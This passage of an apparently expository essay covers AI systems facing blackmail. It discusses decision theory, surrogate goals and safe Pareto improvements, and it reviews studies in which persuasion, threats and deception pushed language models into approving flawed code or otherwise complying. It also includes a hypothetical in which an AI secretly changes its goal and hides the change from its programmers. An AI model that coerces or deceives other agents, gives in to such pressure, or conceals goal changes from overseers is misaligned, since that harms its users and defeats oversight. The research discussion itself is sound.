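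None of this helps with mechanical blackmail. EDT and CDT both recommend paying once the blackmailer's program is running, so Arthur pays in all eight cases. Hugh could instead give any payment to a blackmailer a score of zero, whatever the consequences. Oesterheld mentions that an overseer could score by such a rule but assumes that the scores estimate how good the world is. Hugh would probably find it harder to stick to the rule if he scored Arthur after seeing his own secrets in the newspaper.

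Oesterheld's proofs cover single decisions by agents that follow EDT or CDT. He leaves open which theory real reinforcement learning algorithms follow, and how other decision theories would fare. His model also excludes some correlations between copies of the same program that ordinary causal graphs can't represent.

### Larger stakes and many copies

Even an AI that reacts exactly as its overseer would may be easier to blackmail, because it faces different threats. Hugh, the overseer, is safe from most distant superintelligences because he can't work out what they want, but Arthur, the AI, might be able to. If Arthur then predicts how Hugh would rate each action "if he understood the situation," the prediction leaves out the ignorance that protected Hugh. An AI that imitates Hugh would keep more of this protection, provided it predicts what he would do given only the thoughts he would have.

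The stakes may also be higher. Alice would lose 500 dollars by carrying out her threat, so demanding 1,000 dollars from Bob is worthwhile only if he is more than one-third likely to pay. If an AI manages a large fund for Bob and she can demand a million dollars, a 0.05% chance of payment is enough. Bob's occasional moments of weakness then make a threat worthwhile, even though his character is the same.

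Oesterheld notes that successful software normally exists in many copies. This can make it worthwhile to research how an AI responds to threats. If finding out how Bob responds cost Alice 10,000 dollars, she would never bother, since she could get at most 1,000 dollars out of him. But suppose 1,000 copies of an AI each look after 10,000 dollars for different owners and all respond to threats in the same way. Researching the AI for the same 10,000 dollars would cost her 10 dollars per copy and raise her threshold only from 33.3% to 34%.

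Alice could also skip the research and threaten one copy. If it refuses, she loses 500 dollars and stops. If it pays, the others will pay too, and she collects a million dollars in all. This is worth trying if she thinks there is more than a 0.05% chance that the AI will pay, whereas with Bob alone the chance would have to be more than one third.

The copies also give their owners a better reason to refuse. Paying Alice saves the first owner 9,000 dollars, but it invites 999 more demands, which cost the other owners a total of 999,000 dollars. An overseer who realized that her answer would apply to every copy might refuse where Bob would pay. But if the AI asks her to rate one action in one situation, she may think only about the 9,000 dollars.

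The premise that an AI faces the same threats as its designers is therefore doubtful for any AI that is powerful or widely copied. Christiano's more general reason not to be too worried was that an AI that defers to people can use a poor decision theory for a while, because people can correct it later. He thought the philosophical problems looked urgent only if decisions about AI were long-term commitments. This is reassuring if the AI has lost 1,000 dollars to Alice, but much less so if it has given a threatener control over something that people can't get back, or has accepted a new goal that requires it to stop deferring to them.

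### Models of human text

A language model may inherit its reactions to threats from many more people than its overseers. Developers first train the model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then train it further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. The model may therefore have learned to respond to threats as people do in novels, news reports and online arguments, even if its overseers would respond differently.

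Two studies suggest that models copy some human reactions to social pressure, though neither involved threats. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, found that classic persuasion techniques raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that models in a lower-status role were more likely to comply with unsafe requests, an effect also known in humans.

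Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better if you threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, tested this on five models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. They used 198 very difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered each question 25 times with the plain prompt and 25 times with each of eight additions to it. Some additions were threats to punch the model, kick a puppy or report the model to HR. One was an email saying that the model would be shut down if it made a mistake. Others offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars.

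On GPQA, only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and the effects were small. For example, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that the question was important to the user's career changed its accuracy by 4 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, 10 comparisons were significant. The shutdown email sharply lowered both Gemini models' accuracy because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. The largest improvement, about 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, came from a story in which the model needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, its predecessor had been killed for careless work, and good work would earn a billion dollars. Meincke and colleagues treat this improvement as a quirk of one model.

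Accuracy on single questions rose by as much as 36 points and fell by as much as 35. Nobody could tell in advance which prompt would help with which question. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since there were only 25 trials per prompt and the experiment involved thousands of comparisons.

A change in accuracy shows little about whether a model gives in to threats. The threatener in these prompts demands a correct answer, which the model was already trying to give. A model that would do anything to avoid shutdown and one indifferent to it would therefore both give their best answer. If the threat makes no difference, the model may be indifferent to it or may already be doing its best. If accuracy falls, the threat may only have been distracting. To test whether a model gives in, an experimenter has to demand something it would otherwise refuse.

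### Measuring how often models give in

For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) drafted 101 scenarios involving demands backed by threats with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory and threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant if he refuses. The model has to decide whether to give in. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how likely each model was to do so.

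In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted to study a way of redirecting threats, which is trivial for a model that ignores them all, so they changed the prompt until the models' responses varied. The rates they then measured therefore depend heavily on the prompt and don't show how often a model would give in by default. They do show that adding a few sentences to a prompt can make a model that refused every threat sometimes give in.

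Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas if the target refuses. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to these as much as to the real threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this probably comes from the models' training text, because pointless threats are rare in human writing. If someone in a story threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread, they probably have reason to think the victim would hate it, so it is reasonable to predict that the victim will give in.

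If this explanation is right, the models learned from human writing that threats tend to work, and applied this even where a person would see that she had nothing to lose. They would then have a weakness that most people don't, since people don't usually pay to prevent harmless things like pizzas. A blackmailer could exploit this by choosing whichever threat was cheapest to carry out. If it costs Alice 10 dollars to bake some bread and she demands 1,000 dollars not to, her threat is profitable on average as long as the target is more than about 1% likely to pay. However, the tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models from 2023, and the final prompts included instructions not to give in to pointless threats.

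In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models and had them threaten each other. In three of their environments, one AI agent asked another to approve something it should reject, such as code with a security flaw. The reviewing agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini or Gemma 4 31B. In the coercion runs, the experimenters told the first agent to use threats and gave it ways to carry them out, by causing trouble for the reviewer's work or by putting a named human at risk of harm.

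Telling the first agent to coerce the reviewer raised the approval rate by 5.72 percentage points on average, and by 14.96 points among runs in which the agent followed the instruction without breaking other rules. Much of the difference arose because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of its runs. Deception was far more effective, raising the approval rate by 31.20 and 35.53 points on the same two measures. All these figures include the effect of persistence, because an agent told to coerce or deceive could keep trying after a rejection, while a run without such instructions ended at the reviewer's first decision.

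It isn't clear that the threats caused the extra approvals. Kimi K2.6 threatened the reviewer in 98% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never threatened anyone, yet both got approval in 18% of their runs. Nearly all the approvals that followed a threat came either in the reviewer's first reply or after the first agent had also argued its case. When reviewers mentioned the threat in an approval, they never gave it as their reason. When they rejected a request after a threat, they identified the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that it had no bearing on their decision, even when a rejection put the named human at risk.

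Smith and colleagues suggest that the reviewers may have approved because of the arguments alone, or that the arguments may have let them back down without admitting it, as people and governments do to protect their reputation. A model's stated reasons can't show which explanation is right. One could compare runs that use the same arguments with and without a threat, but the agents in these runs wrote their own messages, and 42% of the coercion transcripts also contained a false claim.

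These reviewers gave in less than one would expect if they simply copied human fear, perhaps because developers train recent models to resist manipulation. The threats may also have looked like a test, which Smith and colleagues didn't control for. The experiments compare models with other models, so they can't show whether a model gives in more or less often than its overseer would. A direct test of inheritance would compare how a person and an AI trained to predict her respond to the same threats.

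In another environment, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users, and neither had authority over the other. An agent told to coerce the other got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when told to negotiate fairly. But 44.7% of the coercion runs ended with no meeting, mostly when the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise instead of conceding. (The coercion runs allowed fewer messages, so some of these negotiations might have succeeded with more time.) A target that holds out can therefore still lose if the other agent doesn't back down, just as Bob loses when he refuses a stubborn Alice.

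## Defences and their limits

Christiano wanted to consult overseers more often about cases so strange that the overseers suspect they are in a simulation, and he suggested a way to identify those cases.

### A button for strange cases

One defence could be to give the overseer a button that reads "This is weird, I'm probably in a simulation," which she would press whenever she would start to behave oddly. The AI can predict when she would press it, just as it predicts her other responses. Its designers could then consult her on those cases far more often than on the rest.

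Suppose the AI makes a million decisions a day and consults its overseer on one in 100,000, or ten a day. If 20 of the million would make her press the button, she sees one of these only every 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. If the designers instead have the AI consult her on one in four of these strange cases, she sees five a day, and the AI's predictions of her behaviour in such cases rest on real examples.

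The extra consultations should also change what she believes. Suppose she thinks that someone simulates her facing a strange case once every hundred days on average. Real strange cases ordinarily reach her one-fiftieth as often, so when she sees one, she should be about 98% sure that she is in a simulation. With five real cases a day, that falls to 0.2%. To bring it back to 98%, a simulator would have to run about 250 simulations a day, 25,000 times as many as before. Christiano claimed that she would have no more reason to suspect a simulation than she had before anyone built the AI.

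He didn't think it obvious that this would work, but he saw a clear path to fixing the problem. He also pointed out that designers already have to do something very similar when they find the cases that the AI predicts badly and ask people about them. He expected the same approach to help with an AI that believes it is in a simulation, as long as people give it feedback on at least one important case where the belief makes it behave strangely.

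The hard part is recognizing the strange cases. If the AI misses two of the 20, it consults the overseer on those two only at the ordinary rate, and she sees one of them about every 137 years. She therefore almost never corrects the AI on the cases it fails to recognize. False alarms are also a problem. If the AI wrongly flags one ordinary case in a thousand, it flags about a thousand a day, and consulting her on a quarter of these would add 250 consultations a day.

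The button could also undermine itself. An overseer who knows that real people see strange cases every day has less reason to suspect a simulation, so she may stop pressing it. The AI would then stop picking out these cases, and they would become rare again. To avoid this, she would have to press the button whenever a case would have alarmed her if the extra consultations had not made such cases common.

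In ALBA, Christiano's series of increasingly capable AIs, a question for the third AI had about a one in $10^{15}$ chance of reaching a person. If each AI passed on a quarter of the strange cases, a strange case would have a one in 64 chance. But each AI would have to recognize the case as strange, and the weaker ones may not understand what the strongest one has noticed.

The overseer's past answers may be of little use in predicting how she will respond to a new kind of case, such as the first good evidence of a threat from a distant superintelligence. The designers could test her with an invented case, but she might guess that it was invented. Her feedback also comes after the AI has acted, so it can improve only later decisions. For a very short list of strange cases, the AI could wait for her answer instead of predicting it.

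The button doesn't help against the asset trader's rival. A threat to burn down a warehouse isn't weird, so the overseer wouldn't press the button. If the AI consulted her, she would confirm that she would rather buy the bonds.

### Keeping distant minds out of the AI's thoughts

In Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Yudkowsky recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all. An AI that never models a distant superintelligence can't work out what that superintelligence threatens or conclude that the superintelligence is probably running a simulation. Yudkowsky knew of no task that would require an AI to think about aliens, unless perhaps people trusted it to act in the world entirely on its own judgment.

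Blackmail was only one of his reasons. He also worried that an AI might model a hostile mind in so much detail that the mind could manipulate it from the inside, and that modelled aliens might be conscious and suffer. In his example of blackmail, an AI models a paperclip maximizer and concludes that the maximizer will do something terrible unless the AI changes its own goal to making paperclips and hides the change from its programmers.

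Christiano thought that if people can imagine such scenarios, it is "pretty futile" to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering them. Even according to the proposal, an advanced AI would naturally come across the question. For example, it might wonder why we have never seen any aliens, and several possible explanations involve very powerful civilizations. The designers would therefore have to block a line of thought that the AI has good reasons to pursue.

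It is also unclear how an AI could avoid a subject without some idea of what the subject is. A filter might catch the word "alien" but miss a hypothesis about "whatever process produced this data," which could be an alien. A language model's training text probably includes discussions of Roko's basilisk, and removing them wouldn't prevent a capable model from reinventing the idea.

An AI that can't think about aliens may also mispredict people who do. If Helen, the person in the 2012 formalization, would spend part of her second century worrying about the steelmaker, an AI that can't think about steelmakers will mispredict what she writes, even if the answer it predicts might be better than her real one.

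A weaker measure is to let the AI have these thoughts and make sure that people notice. Arbital suggests alarms that go off when the AI starts to imagine how distant superintelligences might plan to attack it. It also advises against designs in which a false belief about the AI's surroundings is enough to cause a catastrophe. The programmers should directly control some check, such as a switch that sends the AI a signal. A distant simulator can't press a switch on Earth, even though it may be able to change the AI's beliefs about who its programmers are.

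Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the danger of a hostile mind inside the AI. Christiano thought it would matter only if AI development on Earth were so slow that speculating about aliens had become the best way to build a powerful AI. He expected that by then the AI would be thinking about how to think, and its designers would already need it to judge its own robustness well. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI capable of far more than its limited goals lead it to do, and he thought a much smaller mind inside it, without those limits, could still be dangerous.

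Exclusion may be unnecessary if an AI can't find out what a distant blackmailer wants. One critic argued that the blackmailer can't leave hints, because they could reach only the simulated copies, and a copy that found one would know it was in a simulation. The original on Earth would have to deduce the demand without hints, and it could imagine any number of blackmailers with incompatible demands. The critic accepted that if simulated copies outnumber the original, the AI is right to take this into account. Another participant thought that an AI could look for a superintelligence's hints much as we do with a person who isn't being honest with us, but advised against trying because in many cultures' stories about bargaining with demons, the bargain almost never goes well.

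Even if exclusion worked perfectly, it would leave the AI exposed to manipulation by the agents it interacts with. For example, an AI that trades assets has to model its competitors, so its designers can't forbid it to think about what a rival might do.

### Leaving the question for later

Christiano preferred to let people settle the difficult questions later, when they know more. He made the case for decision theory in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. Let $U(w)$ be how good he would judge a possible world $w$ to be after an idealized process of reflection. An AI with this goal would look for the action $a$ that maximizes

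$$\mathbb{E}[U(w) \mid do(a)].$$

But to build it, the designers would have to decide what $do(a)$ means, which Eve, Carl and Fiona disagree about, and how likely each world is. Christiano therefore defined $U'(a)$ as how good he would judge the action $a$ to be after the same reflection. The AI maximizes $\mathbb{E}[U'(a)]$, and its designers don't have to choose a decision theory, because the person reflecting will choose one.

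To judge an action, the person may have to understand its consequences, which could be very complicated. Christiano replied that she needs to understand them only as well as the AI does, since the AI wouldn't choose an action for an effect it can't foresee. He also thought actions might be easier to judge than worlds, because someone evaluating a whole possible world might have to think for so long that she became a very different person.

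Deference matters because an agent may never discover that its decision theory is wrong. Many decision theories give an agent that uses them no reason to switch. An AI that relies on its own judgment therefore has to start with the right theory, while people can still correct an AI that defers to them. A participant in a related discussion called the wrong decision theory a "really mild failure mode." Designers who couldn't handle that would have no hope of handling an AI that was working against them.

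But the AI still has to do something when a blackmail letter arrives before anyone has finished reflecting. Suppose Arthur faces mechanical blackmail on Hugh's behalf. Arthur thinks that Hugh, after long reflection, will agree with Fiona with probability $r$ and with Carl otherwise. Both count paying as a loss of $1,000, but Carl counts refusing as a loss of $1,000,000 and Fiona counts it as no loss at all. Arthur's expected rating is then higher for refusing only if

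$$1{,}000{,}000\,(1-r) < 1{,}000,$$

so he pays unless he is more than 99.9% sure that Hugh will side with Fiona. Arthur is only being cautious, but a blackmailer who can predict this caution will find him nearly as good a target as Carl. The rating scale makes a big difference. If Hugh gives the better action a 1 and the other a 0, Arthur refuses as soon as he thinks Fiona is more likely to be right.

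Hugh, the overseer, can correct Arthur, the AI, after Arthur loses $1,000, but not after Arthur gives in to a demand like that of Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer, which demanded that an AI change its goal and keep the change secret. Designers could forbid the AI to make any concession that people couldn't later reverse. But the AI would have to recognize such concessions, and a stubborn blackmailer might still carry out the threat if the AI refused.

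Waiting also lets Alice bind herself to carrying out her threats while Hugh is still reflecting, so he may have to choose his policy after she has committed. But it keeps him from rushing into a commitment that conflicts with hers.

Christiano's reservations were about how advanced AIs will work internally. They probably won't calculate the value of every possible action, since they will also have to decide what to think about. Maximizing the expected goodness of the world might be a useful principle for organizing all of an AI's parts, and he didn't know whether maximizing the expected approval of actions would work as well. He thought this was the best reason to study decision theory now, but a weaker one than people often assume. A related worry is that if people don't understand good decision-making, the systems they do understand will lose out to systems they don't.

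### What developers have published

Developers can also give an AI a firm rule in advance, so that it doesn't have to judge each threat as it comes. *Claude's constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. It makes an exception for some situations, including those in which "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation." Blackmail fits this description, because a rival who knows that an AI weighs every threat on its merits has an incentive to design a threat that the AI will judge worth giving in to. The constitution also gives the usual objection that people may follow rules rigidly where they don't serve their purpose. For example, a rule against ever paying would cost Bob $10,000 if Alice turned out to be stubborn.

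OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present tests of how well models follow the Spec. They summarize its subjects as conflicting instructions, limits on what models may do, risky situations, sensitive topics, and defaults for honesty and style, among others. Threats aren't on their list, although a threat could come under several of these headings. Public tests of this kind could help against blackmail, because a rule against giving in to threats deters only those threateners who believe that the model follows it.

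### Giving threats a harmless target

If a deterrent fails and the threatener carries out the threat, the target suffers the full harm. A surrogate goal would reduce that harm. It is an extra goal, of no real importance, that an agent adopts so that blackmailers will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to Oesterheld, who proposed it in 2016 while working there. Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea.

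In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent who wants money but cares more about staying alive. A blackmailer might threaten to kill her unless she pays. To prevent this, she makes herself care intensely that no platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm ever exists. The blackmailer now threatens to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, she is horrified but survives.

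Suppose Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money. The AI that handles Bob's money has a surrogate goal, which makes it as averse to Alice burning $500 of her own money as to her pressing the button. It gives in to either threat 90% of the time, and Alice has bound herself to carry out whichever threat she makes. She expects to gain $850 either way. Bob expects to lose $1,900 if she threatens to press the button, but only $900 if she threatens to burn her own money. The surrogate goal protects Bob from the consequences of refusing, but not from extortion, since he still pays Alice just as often.

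### Making the surrogate attractive enough

Alice will threaten the surrogate only if this suits her at least as well as threatening Bob's savings. If she had to burn $700 to have the same effect on the AI, she would go back to threatening his savings. If she had to burn only $50, she would switch, but her threat would then be worthwhile whenever the AI was more than about 5% likely to pay, instead of one third, so Bob would get more threats. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate that makes threats neither more nor less attractive. The platinum sphere might fail this test because it would weigh nearly 900 kilograms and be expensive to make.

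Baumann worries that threateners might punish people for trying to make threats less attractive, and would aim the punishment at what those people originally cared about. He doesn't consider this decisive, but suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying anything more hostile.

Bob may not know how much each threat would cost Alice to carry out. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this kind of private information as one of two key obstacles. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a threatener who knows better than the target how carrying out each threat would affect the threatener's own reputation. Suppose that pressing the button costs some blackmailers $300 and others $700. A surrogate threat that costs $500 attracts only the $700 group. To attract everyone, Bob would have to lower the surrogate's price to $300, which would make threatening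 him cheaper for the $700 group.

The surrogate goal also shouldn't affect ordinary behaviour. An agent that hates a certain kind of platinum sphere can mostly ignore it, because such spheres don't occur naturally. The agent could instead care about the sphere only when someone makes it as part of a threat, but then it has to tell threats from trades, which can be hard. A blackmailer might threaten both the surrogate and original goals to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests making the agent hate bigger spheres more, so that a blackmailer who wants a stronger threat can make a bigger sphere.

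Alice also has to believe that Bob's AI has the surrogate goal. Once the AI has the goal, it has a reason to keep it secret, since nobody would threaten to make spheres without knowing that someone minds. Bob should therefore announce the goal before the AI adopts it, or build the AI with it from the start. A threatener who can accurately simulate the AI could check whether it has the goal, so being easy to predict helps the target in this case.

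Yudkowsky thought surrogate goals failed because an agent that really hates platinum spheres has a reason to adopt another surrogate to protect itself from threats to make them. Baumann replied that the agent could also be made to value keeping its current goals. An agent that follows updateless decision theory wouldn't need to change its goals, since it could adopt a policy of treating threats to make spheres as if they were serious.

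Another problem arises when several agents care about the same thing. If a person and her relatives all want her to live, but each picks a different surrogate, a blackmailer who wants to pressure the whole family will do better by threatening her life than by threatening any one surrogate.

### Surrogate goals in language models

An AI that predicts its overseer can't get a surrogate goal just by making more accurate predictions. If Alice threatens to burn her own money, Hugh, the overseer, will say that Arthur, the AI, should let her. To have the surrogate goal, Arthur would have to ask what Hugh would say if Alice had threatened his savings, and Hugh would have to agree to this substitution beforehand.

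Oesterheld and colleagues tried this kind of substitution on language models, with burning money as the surrogate. The model first decides whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money. In a separate conversation, it rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, such as paying for negative advertisements. In a third conversation, it responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The separation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in.

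Researchers compared the three-step method with three alternatives. The first was a single prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, of GPT-3.5 on examples in which it responded to a threat to burn money as it would to the matching ordinary threat. The third used fine-tuning only to improve the rewriting step. The three-step method and fine-tuning the whole response both came close to making the model treat the two kinds of threat alike, and the single prompt did much worse.

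The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, to test whether the models would start protecting banknotes in those cases too. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and the single prompt changed them by more than 10 when the models didn't reason first.

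GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step method gave usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on general tests of ability when given the single prompt, apparently because it refused more questions.

These experiments tested only how the target behaves. No threatener had to choose between burning money and buying negative advertisements, so the experiments don't show that surrogate goals would deflect threats. The scenarios also made the substitution easy, because each threat had an obvious counterpart and the model could only give in or refuse. A real business might answer negative advertisements with positive ones, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

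### Agreements that don't depend on who would have won

A surrogate goal is one example of a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have behaved. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) consider people who send representatives to play a game for them. They ask whether these people could agree on instructions that leave all of them at least as well off as telling the representatives to do their best, without first working out how the representatives would have played.

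In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Each may be convinced that the other will swerve, and then neither will accept a compromise. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this problem by having the drivers write down "dare" or "swerve" instead of driving. The drivers commit in advance to what they will do for each pair of answers. In the table, the first driver's payoff comes first.

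| Choices | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from a third move, conceding, which only the second driver can make. It gives the first driver 8 and her nothing. She would never concede without the agreement, because swerving is always better for her. But if he writes "dare" and she writes "swerve," the agreement requires her to concede and him to pay her 3, which leaves him with 5 and her with 3.

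If both write "dare," a random draw makes them crash five times in twelve and swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 each. The agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5. This halves the differences between payoffs, so each driver has the same reasons for daring or swerving as before. A driver who is sure of winning without the agreement should be just as sure of winning with it. If they instead agreed never to crash, neither would have much reason to write "swerve."

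This argument assumes that the players never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other player does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second assumption formally and studies agreements that the parties can verify afterwards. Language models might violate the second assumption, since adding a few sentences to a prompt can change how often they give in to threats.

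Without the option to concede, every outcome except a crash has a total value of 6, so payments between the drivers can't help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the drivers sell a kind of reverse insurance to an outsider. If both write "dare," they take an outcome worth 6 in total instead of crashing and pay the outsider 24, which leaves them with the same −18 as a crash. If each dares one time in six, this happens once in 36 games, so the contract is worth 24/36, or two thirds, to the outsider. The drivers split the price whatever happens. They must not learn the price until they have played, because it could reveal what the outsider expects them to do.

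Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Combining written choices with payments made safe improvements substantially more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. But a game often has several such improvements, and the players may prefer different ones. Payments tended to make this disagreement worse, because they let one player take more of the gain at the other's expense. If the players can't agree on an improvement, they play the original game.

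Two AIs need time to agree on a safe Pareto improvement before either makes a commitment. If they can read each other's code, they can verify a cooperative agreement, but as *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out, this might also make aggressive commitments more believable. Suppose each AI can lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and neither can check what the other has done until a day later. Both may lock in the demand on the first day. If they had agreed on a safe Pareto improvement beforehand, the resulting conflict could do less damage, though the two demands would still be incompatible.
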